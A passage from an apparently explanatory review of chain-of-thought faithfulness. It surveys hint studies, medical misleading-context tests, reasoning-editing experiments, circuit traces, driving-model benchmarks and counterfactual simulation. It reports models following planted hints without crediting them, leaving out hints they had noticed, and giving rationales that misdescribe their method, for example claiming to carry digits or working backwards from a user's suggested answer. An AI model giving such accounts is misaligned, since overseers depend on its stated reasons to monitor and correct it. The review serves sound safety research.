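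Finally, developers have since released much stronger models than these. The exact shifts are unlikely to carry over to current judges, and only tests of newer models can show whether their reasons also leave out what moved the verdict.

### What newer models leave out

Young tested twelve open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the model's answer to the one the hint favoured, and the chain of thought credited the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation.

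Young's results can't safely be read as a large improvement on Chen's, because DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% in 2025, scored 74.8% when Young tested it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the reader applied a broader definition of a mention. The choice of reader alone can change the rate greatly. A second method, which began with a keyword search and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the Stanford professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. The models probably nearly always brought up the professor but often did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The lower figure is the relevant one for a claim about causes.

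The kind of hint also mattered. Models credited a hint in 79.4% of cases when the answer was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. Real work often involves pressure to be consistent but rarely involves stolen answer keys, so the overall average may overstate how often models would credit what influences them in practice.

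Users of a deployed system often see only the final answer and its short explanation. In Young's study, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers, according to a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% for the chains of thought and 0% for the final answers.

#### A study of under-reporting

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put misleading hints into exam questions for eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Under ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, and GPT-5.2 did so in 2%. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them.

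The 20.7% covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. In Mehta's full tally, 3,008 rationales from trials that did not tell models to report hints left the hint out, but the model had picked the hinted answer in only 382 of these. In the other seven-eighths or so, the omission was harmless. Across all trials, models picked the hinted answer 1,281 times and left the hint out in those same 382 cases, or 30%, which is far lower than four in five but still high. The 1,281 includes trials with the instruction to report hints, in which every rationale counted as a mention, so the omission rate under ordinary instructions must be higher than 30%.

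The 99.4% is weak evidence of concealment. The follow-up question named hints and metadata, and the model could then find them in the original question. A "yes" would therefore describe the text correctly but reveal little about what the model had used earlier. Mehta concedes that the follow-up question may have prompted the answer.

Telling the models to check for hints and report them seemed to work, since every response in Mehta's test then counted as mentioning a hint. But in a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% under this instruction, and the models followed the misleading hints more often. They also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. That figure may be partly an artefact, because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint", so a response saying "I see no hints here" would count as reporting one. Telling the models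 only that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no detectable difference.

### Clinical judgements

The closest published parallel to the airline's sorting system comes from medicine, where the verdict also depends on technical findings and a wrong one can hurt somebody. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 questions like those in American medical licensing exams. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Without hints, all three had answered most questions correctly. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did.

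A model may treat such a hint as an instruction from the user, in which case following it reflects misplaced obedience more than hidden bias. The explanation is still misleading, because it gives clinical reasons for an option the model would probably have rejected without the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues also repeated a version of Turpin's ordering test, with example questions whose correct answer was always B. This time the ordering had almost no effect, and the models chose B in only 1% or 2% of the cases where it was wrong. Newer models may no longer have this weakness, or the questions may have been too easy for the ordering to affect the answers. Either way, the explanations correctly omitted the ordering.

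In a larger study, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two ways of misleading a model. The study added one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version the sentence was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and in the other it only asserted that the same option was correct. The study tested two open models and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026 and is the newest model in any of these tests.

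The bare assertion misled the models more often than the fabricated evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after fabricated evidence, and the two open models showed the same pattern at higher rates. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, but one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4.

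For a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the output mentioned the added sentence. OpenAI does not show GPT-5.4's full chain of thought, so for that model they could read only the final response. It left out the assertion in 87% of cases and the fabricated evidence in 52%. As in Mehta's study, these figures include cases in which the model resisted. Here, though, the breakdown is available:

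| GPT-5.4's responses that do not mention the added sentence | Share that chose the wrong option it favoured |
|---|---|
| The sentence asserted the answer | 61% |
| The sentence gave fabricated evidence | 2% |

After an assertion, about 53% of GPT-5.4's responses (61% of 87%) gave the wrong answer without mentioning the assertion that had prompted it. After fabricated evidence, GPT-5.4 had nearly always ignored the evidence when its response did not mention it. A reader who sees no mention of an outside influence cannot tell which case applies without knowing what was in the input.

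The two open models do show their chains of thought, and these mentioned the added sentence far more often than the final responses did. A weaker model read gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought without knowing what had been added, and picked out 46% of the misled decisions at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Given a description of typical signs, it picked out 78%, but this figure is optimistic because Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the description from the same data. When it read only the final responses, it never picked out more than 32%.

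### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete but still describe the model's reasoning correctly, since any account in words leaves out most of a network's computation. They therefore object when people conclude from such tests that the rationale is unfaithful. A rationale can also mention a hint that had no effect. In their view, the test measures whether a model reports a known change to its input, which is useful to know but is not the same as faithfulness.

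The hint may also affect the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned in it. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a subtle bias that builds up over many sentences, each of which then contributes to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of such indirect effects by moving chains of thought between hinted and unhinted questions. If they are right, a chain of thought can omit the hint and still influence the answer.

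Their other main argument relies on repeated sampling. They generated 128 rationales per question and kept the *n* whose answers had moved to the hinted option. If *c* of these mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one mention is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and a hint from a professor, this chance was close to 0.9 with sixteen rationales. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since the model sometimes mentions the hint.

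This is less reassuring than it sounds, because any mention rate above zero produces a rising curve, whatever the reason for the omissions. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its rationales on every question, a set of sixteen would contain at least one mention about 89% of the time. A maintenance engineer reads only one paragraph per defect, and would not see what the model might mention in fifteen others. For metadata and visual-marker hints, the small models' curves stayed nearly flat, which by Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning points to real unfaithfulness. The model they used to detect mentions was also poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of those that existed.

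Still, the distinction between a false account and an incomplete one is sound. The experiments do not show that the reasons in a rationale are false or had no effect on the verdict. When GPT-4o praised an answer's clarity, clarity may well have counted in the answer's favour, alongside the date. An experimenter would have to vary the clarity to find out.

The tests still show that a reader cannot take a factor's absence from a rationale as evidence that it had no effect on the verdict. Changing the planted details changed the verdict, so they were not minor factors that a sensible summary would drop. A rationale that omits one therefore fails the completeness condition that Barez and colleagues set, even if every sentence in it is true. Barez and colleagues reply briefly to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. An incomplete rationale is as useless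 as a false one for supporting the airline's claim that the model decides *only* on technical condition.

### Influences that nobody planted

A planted detail tests for only one influence, which someone has to think of beforehand. The judge studies may contain another influence that the labels were not designed to detect. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o chose the first of the two stories in at least 61% of pairs under every arrangement of date and source labels. The first stories may have been better, or GPT-4o may have favoured whatever came first. Swapping the order of the stories would separate these explanations, but the study swapped only the labels.

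Good results for planted details are also hard to extend to natural ones. A planted hint is usually a conspicuous sentence that names an answer, and Young's comparison with Chen suggests that more explicit hints may be easier for models to mention. Real influences can be much less distinct. The airline can vary the departure time because it already suspects that it matters. But the model might also defer more readily when a mechanic writes confidently, when the report comes from a large maintenance base, or when the aircraft's history is long enough to obscure an earlier leak. The engineers couldn't remove any of these influences by deleting a sentence, and a model that reliably mentioned the departure time could still leave out all of them.

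## Whether the stated reasons do any causal work

A rationale can leave out a cause, and it can also include an idle reason, one that made no difference to the verdict, such as the second hydraulic system in the landing-gear example. Tests with planted influences can't find idle reasons, because they check only whether the rationale mentions the influence the experimenter planted.

A sentence in the model's rationale can name a factor that affects the verdict and still have no effect itself. The leak rate affects the verdict because the model reads it in the mechanic's report, and it may make no difference whether the model then writes it down again. Engineers therefore test the factor and the sentence separately. To test whether the second hydraulic system affects the verdict, they change it in the report and check whether the verdict changes. To test the model's sentence about that system,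 they edit or delete the sentence instead. This second test makes sense only for a chain of thought, since text written after the verdict cannot have influenced it.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, separate two routes from a question to an answer. The question can shape the chain of thought, which then shapes the answer. But the model can still read the question when it answers, so the question can also affect the answer directly. With *Q* for the question, *T* for the text and *V* for the verdict, they call the process faithful if the question affects the verdict only through the text:

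$$P(V \mid Q, T) = P(V \mid T)$$

Meeting this condition would not be enough for the airline, because the departure time could still influence the paragraph without appearing in it. Most experiments test a weaker condition, which is that the verdict sometimes changes when someone alters the text but keeps the question the same.

### Editing the chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised the standard edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

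In one test, researchers cut off the model's stated reasoning after each sentence, asked for the answer at that point, and compared it with the answer after the full reasoning. If the answer no longer changes after the first sentence, the later sentences did not produce it.

In another test, a second model replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version, and the original model continued from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. Multiplying the two gives 7.2%, the correct option. When the inserted sentence gave the second figure as 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It was evidently relying on the written reasoning, because the question still gave the figure as 24%.

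The table below shows the results for four of the eight sets. The first two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the possible positions of the cut or the mistake.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
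| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning made little difference on easy science questions, which the model could almost always answer correctly without it, but a large difference on algebra. On logic questions, cutting the reasoning changed about a quarter of the answers but barely changed accuracy, which shows that the reasoning can affect answers without improving them.

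Lanham and colleagues made two further edits to test whether the text might help for reasons a reader could not see. First, because the exact wording might carry hidden information, they had a model reword the opening sentences without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed. Second, because the model might simply gain from having more words to process before it answers, they replaced the text with rows of dots. Accuracy was no better than with no text.

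On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than one with 175 billion. A more capable model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so the reasoning it writes less often affects its answer. These models are from 2023 and wrote very short chains of thought, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But there is a clear reason to expect models to rely more on written reasoning when they find a question harder, and later work also finds this pattern.

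Zaman and Srivastava later applied a version of the dots test to chains of thought in which the model followed a hint without mentioning it. They replaced the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and counted the original as faithful if the answer changed. If the model picks the hinted option with its own text but not with the dots, the text affected the answer even though it omits the hint.

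### Why an edit can mislead

An edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would write. Barez and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour can then become unpredictable, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily show that the edited step mattered. They regard it as an open problem to tell whether the answer changed because the step mattered or because the edited text was unusual for the model.

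Suppose the airline's model writes its paragraph before the verdict, and an engineer changes "the leak is well below the limit" to "the leak is well above the limit". The report still gives two drops a minute and the manual still allows five. If the model now marks the defect "fix before flight", it may have relied on the sentence, or it may have become cautious because the paragraph contradicts the report. A better edit would have the model write the paragraph many times and take the replacement sentence from one of those versions, although the model may never produce the alternative the engineer wants to test.

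An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The answer may not depend on a particular sentence because the same fact is in the report, or because another sentence supports the same verdict. In the test with inserted mistakes, the model may correct the mistake in the text that follows. That text would then have helped produce the answer, but the test would count the unchanged answer as a sign that the text had no effect. This problem matters more for recent reasoning models, which often check their work as they go.

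### Changing the model instead of the text

Instead of editing the text, researchers can change the network, for example by removing the knowledge behind a step. If a chain of thought relies on the fact that hydraulic fluid is flammable, experimenters train the model to lose that fact and see whether its answer changes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work of this kind by Tutek and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. This method addresses one weakness of deleting a sentence from the text, which is that the fact it stated may remain in the network. But removing one fact from the network may damage related ones, and the answer could change for that reason.

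Wang, Wang and their co-authors ran a different test on five open models with at most 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question directly and then again after a chain of thought. A tool called a sparse autoencoder broke down the network's internal state at the moment of answering into many separate features, which the researchers treated as concepts. They measured how far the concepts in the two runs overlapped. Then they removed the shared concepts from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

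$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer after removing the shared concepts})$$

The overlap was generally high, but it hardly predicted the causal effect. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median drop in probability, compared with about 50% expected by chance. High overlap is therefore not evidence that the reasoning and the answer had the same basis. Some of the shared concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written text.

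Removing the shared concepts together lowered the answer's probability far more than removing an equal number of concepts that were active in only one run. But the test probably can't show that the written steps had any effect. The researchers kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the text, and they examined the network at the moment it answered. Some of the shared concepts may therefore represent the answer itself, and removing those would lower its probability however the model had reached it.

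### Tracing an answer through the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, computed some of its outputs. They built a substitute network whose parts are easier to interpret, traced which parts influenced which on a given prompt, and checked the result by suppressing the corresponding activity in the real model.

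When asked for 36 + 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Carrying the 1 would justify the answer, but the researchers found no sign that the model had done it. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums in a way that nobody had described to it. An engineer who believed the explanation would expect the model to make the same errors as a person who forgets to carry, and might not test for errors in the estimate.

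In a harder example, the model wrote a chain of thought before its answer. It had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it cannot do unaided. The prompt also included the user's own answer, 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. The trace showed that it had worked backwards to 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the activity for "4", "5" or division moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested a different answer, its written working led to that one instead.

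If someone had changed the 0.8 to 0.6 in the text, the model might well have gone on to answer 3. An editing test would then have shown that the step affected the answer, as it would in a real calculation, but would not have shown that the model had originally worked backwards from the answer to the step.

The same study contains a case where the model's explanation was faithful. When finding the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the trace showed that it was. A misleading suggestion from the user did not change the result.

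Medical prompts gave more mixed results. The model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The prompt never named the condition, but the model had represented it internally before answering. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, so the explanation had named a real cause even though it was written after the answer. For another patient, with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model asked about chest pain. It wrote that chest pain could indicate a blocked heart artery, but the trace showed only weak links from the listed symptoms to that diagnosis.

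These traces are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small part of the computation. They could not explain why the model used the suggested cosine answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human effort. The traces show that a model can describe a method it did not use, but they do not show how often this happens.

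### Errors that disappear without comment

Sometimes the text alone shows that a model's answer did not come from the reasoning it wrote. For example, a model may miscalculate the side of a triangle but then use the correct length. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction.

It is unclear how often models silently correct errors in their written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) is credited with the finding, but its 2026 version reports negative results for silent error correction, except where the models had probably seen the problems during training. The written reasoning in those cases still counts as idle, because a memorised solution would be a route to the answer that the model did not write down. But those cases give little reason to expect silent correction on a new maintenance report, which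 the model would not have seen in training.

Arcuschin and colleagues have better evidence for a related fault, which they call an unfaithful illogical shortcut. On hard mathematics problems, models sometimes reached a correct conclusion through a step that did not support it, and presented the result as proved. In a separate run, the same model classified the step as illogical. A reader can catch this fault by checking each step, but cannot tell from the text when a model's explanation falsely describes carrying the 1.

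### Parallel routes and backup routes

Barez and colleagues propose two explanations for this mismatch. The first is that a language model computes many things in parallel, while text presents things one after another. For 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer as a fact, find it in the eight times table and calculate it, but a written explanation will usually describe only one of these. The second is that the routes may be redundant, so that another takes over if one fails. Researchers call this the Hydra effect, and it would explain why deleting a step from a chain of thought often doesn't change the answer.

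Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the direct evidence comes from small models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, but they expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because these share the same basic architecture. Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, offers some support. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but it also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

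The architectural argument explains how a mismatch can arise, but does not show that one must. Barez and colleagues' own standard allows a faithful account to simplify as long as it keeps the important causes. A few sentences can also describe parallel processes. For example, the model could have written that it estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately.

### When the text serves as working memory

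The best argument that written reasons causally affect a model's judgements comes from the same architecture. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, passes each word through a fixed number of layers. Later words can use results from earlier ones, but a result from a high layer can return to a lower one only if the model writes it down as a word, which then enters at the bottom layer like any other input.

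*Chain of Thought Monitorability* concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the text. It describes the chain of thought as the model's working memory for hard problems, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication. It says people can normally read the chain of thought because models learn to use language from human writing. The paper has about forty signatories, including researchers from several competing developers.

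Theory and experiment both support this. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve certain serial problems of growing size, such as deciding whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, without written steps. It also describes parts of networks, called iteration heads, that use the last written step to produce the next. In an analysis of 20 benchmarks that it cites, written reasoning brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small or negative gains elsewhere. The algebra problems in the 2023 editing tests fit this pattern.

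A model may need the extra tokens that written reasoning provides without needing what the words mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models did better on certain tasks after training with meaningless dots or pauses. They also cite experiments in which models trained on corrupted reasoning performed about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. Lanham and colleagues saw no gain from dots, but they had not trained their model to use them.

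If the model does use the words as memory, the text is a cause of the answer, but it may not be a complete account. The argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that other relevant reasoning may not. A model might have to write out a long calculation but choose its starting assumption without writing it down. In the cosine example, the model multiplied a written 0.8 by 5 but didn't show where the 0.8 came from.

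This argument helps little with the airline's sorting task. A model needs only one comparison to see that two drops a minute is below a limit of five, and it can make that comparison before it writes anything. The same is true of many quick classifications, such as whether a test result passes or which of two answers is clearer. A model may give several sentences of reasons for such a verdict without having needed any of them. If the verdict comes first, as it did with the LLM judges that ignored the date in their rationales, the sentences cannot have contributed to it.

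The model's written reasoning would be more useful as evidence for a different maintenance question. Suppose an aircraft has twelve deferred defects with separate deadlines, some of which become shorter when two systems fail together, and the model has to find a repair schedule that meets them all. It would probably have to write down intermediate results, and an error in one would carry through to the schedule. The airline could test this by comparing schedules produced with and without the written steps. If the model did much worse without them, the steps would at least be contributing to the schedule, but the airline would still need to find out what led the model to consider one schedule before another.

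### Whether driving models act on their reasons

Driving models must decide quickly, and there is strong demand for explanations of their decisions. The newest ones, vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce a verdict in the form of a planned path for the car, often with a sentence or more of reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in some designs the text and the path both come from the same visual information, and the path does not depend on the text. Designers have a practical reason to do this, since long written reasoning is too slow for a moving car.

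*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two such models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD. For the same scene, the experimenters inserted rationales that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. OpenREAD responded slightly to the text when the images were removed, but AlpaMayo-1.5 never responded measurably.

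As in other tests with edited text, the model may have ignored the edit because it was unusual. It would not normally call for emergency braking on an empty road, and ignoring such a call would be the right response. But removing the rationale altogether also left the paths almost unchanged. Together, the two results are good evidence that the text had little or no effect on the paths in these models. A safety engineer who read "slowing for the pedestrian" would have learned nothing about why the car slowed, unless separate tests had shown that the text and the path respond to the same things.

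*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a way to run such tests. One test changes the meaning of the reasoning and measures the effect on the path. Another removes an object the reasoning cited, such as a pedestrian, from the image and has the model produce new reasoning and a new path. If the path stays the same, the pedestrian's presence did not affect it, whether or not the sentence about the pedestrian did.

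*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a different result from a robot experiment. The robot's success rate fell from about 97% to 11.5% when the experimenters corrupted its instruction and let it reason from the corrupted version. When they kept the corrupted instruction but inserted the reasoning that the correct one would have called for, success rose to 59.3%. The reasoning text was clearly a cause of the robot's actions. But replacing it recovered only a little over half of the loss, while the experimenters had predicted nearly all, so the instruction must also have affected the actions by a route that bypassed the text.

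Developers can try to train models to tie their reasons more closely to their actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. When people evaluated a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently go with better paths. The paper's training method scored 4% higher on its measure of faithfulness than the best existing alignment method and 18% higher than training on path errors alone.

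Another approach checks each path against the stated reasons while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the reasons refer to things in the scene, such as a cyclist to give way to, while the path is a list of coordinates. A monitor that could compare the two could detect when the stated plan is to stop but the car drives on. Even when the text and the path agree, the text may have had no effect on the path, because both can result from the same camera image.

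## Whether the stated reasons predict the model's other verdicts

A rationale that correctly identifies what caused a verdict should help a reader predict what the model will do when the case changes. If the airline's model deferred a repair because the leak was slow, it should ground the aircraft when the leak is fast. Language models' explanations do help readers make such predictions, which is the best evidence that the explanations contain some information about causes.

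Researchers call the test counterfactual simulation. It has four steps:

1. A reader, who may be a person or another model, sees a case, the model's verdict and its rationale.
2. The experimenter alters the case.
3. The reader predicts the verdict on the altered case.
4. The model judges the altered case afresh, and the experimenter compares its verdict with the prediction.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) contrasts predicting a model's verdicts on other cases with forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the verdict on the original case. Forward simulation is a weak test because the rationale often reveals the verdict.

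In the landing-gear example, the model wrote that the leak was well below the limit, that the fluid level was normal and that a second hydraulic system could take over. An engineer who believes this explanation might make the following predictions.

| Change to the report | Prediction from the paragraph | Model's new verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The leak rises from two drops a minute to six | Fix before flight | Fix before flight |
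| An old cabin-light fault disappears from the history | Safe to defer | Safe to defer |
| The second hydraulic system is out of service | Fix before flight | Safe to defer |
| Departure moves to the next morning | Safe to defer | Fix before flight |

Two of the four predictions are correct. But an engineer who had seen only the report, the manual and the original verdict would probably have made the same four, so the paragraph added nothing. If the model had written that it deferred because the leak was slow and the aircraft was about to leave, regardless of the second system's state, the engineer could have got all four right.

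The useful measure is therefore the improvement over predictions made without the rationale. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this improvement by the largest one possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

*A* is the share of predictions that are correct, measured both with and without the explanation. A gain of 1 means that the explanation eliminated every error, and a negative gain means that it made the reader's predictions less accurate. The airline's paragraph scores 0 and the more candid one scores 1.

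The score depends on which changes the experimenter tries. If nobody had thought of moving the departure, the paragraph would have scored no lower for leaving it out. Verdicts also vary between runs, so a test that records only the more common verdict can miss an effect. In the repeated runs imagined earlier, moving the departure reduced deferrals from 94 in 100 to 61 in 100, but "safe to defer" was still the more common verdict.

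Expert approval of a model's stated reasons is no substitute for testing whether they predict its other verdicts. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reports no correlation between how plausible people found explanations and how well those explanations supported predictions.

### How much explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. In most of the datasets, the altered case in each pair was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. A panel of five language models made the predictions.

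Every model's explanations improved the panel's accuracy. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a normalised gain of 35%. Across models, the normalised gain ranged from 11%, for the smallest model, to 37%. Larger models had larger gains within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

Without explanations, the predictors often expected the verdict to change when it did not, and part of the gain comes from correcting this mistake. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made it in 35% of such cases without explanations and 18% with them. An explanation might reduce these mistakes merely by making the original verdict look well founded, without identifying its cause. The two strongest predictors made fewer of these mistakes without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the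 others.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so a reader who believed the stated principle would have made the wrong prediction.

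Results also varied by subject. The average gain was 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations scored −30%. An airline could not assume that an average over seven datasets applies to hydraulic leaks. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety requires guarantees about the worst case.

The panel included only models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test with people as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues cite it as another positive result.

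For the Qwen 3 models, short explanations written for the user helped the predictors more than the full chains of thought did, even though chains of thought mentioned the hint far more often than final answers did in the tests with planted influences. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. A longer text may contain more of the causes but make it harder to pick out the ones that mattered.

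### The same verdict explained by another model

A rationale may help predict a model's other verdicts because it contains the reasons any sensible judge would give. If most models treat chest pain as a sign of heart disease, an explanation that cites chest pain will help predict the verdicts of all of them. To find out how much an explanation reveals about a particular model, experimenters need to compare it with one written without access to that model's reasoning. The narrator imagined earlier, a second model that receives the case and the verdict and makes up reasons, could write the explanation used for comparison.

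Mayne and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the same question.

| Family whose verdicts the panel predicted | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
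| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which do not write one, also had a small advantage.

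In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. When the experimenters gave the employee more years of service and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got a model's new answer right when they had that model's explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

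Such cases were uncommon, however. Another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the gain reflects what models have in common. The panel was wrong a little over a quarter of the time at the start, which means that a model's own explanation leads to roughly one more correct prediction in a hundred than another model's does.

This does not make the shared reasons false. The other model was explaining its own decision, which it had reached from the full input. If both models weigh chest pain heavily, both explanations name a real cause. A narrator that knew only the verdict would provide a stricter comparison, because its reasons would not come from a decision of its own. The experiment also had to drop any question on which no model from another family agreed with the verdict. Such unusual verdicts are particularly important in an assurance case, and common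 sense helps a reader least with them.

Models may have a larger advantage in describing their own internal workings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Llama-3.1-8B was trained to describe features of its own network, and with under 1% of the training data it reached 71% to 89% of its eventual performance. Qwen3-8B, trained to describe the same Llama features, reached only 24% to 66% of its own eventual performance. But describing one feature is still far from explaining why the model reached a verdict.

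### Reports of decision weights

Another approach is to ask a model how much weight it gives each factor and compare the answer with its choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability*, in the experiment with randomly chosen weights described earlier. They had trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose as 100 invented characters would, such as a Macbeth buying a flat.

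Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations between reported and actual weights rose from about 0.5 to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest figure they know of for people is about 0.8.

The training also improved reports about characters who had not appeared in it, for whom the models had to rely on their existing beliefs. The correlation between the reports and the weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This result is more relevant to a deployed system, whose developers do not know its weights in advance. But because these weights were not random, a model can partly guess from common sense how Jean Valjean would choose a breakfast cereal, so the reports should be compared with another model's guesses. Even with a correlation of 0.7, the reports account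 for only about half of the variation in the weights.

Such reports also describe stable traits, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes, so the airline could not use them to learn whether the departure time decided the verdict on this leak.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked at individual choices. Models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a statistical model to earlier choices:

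$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

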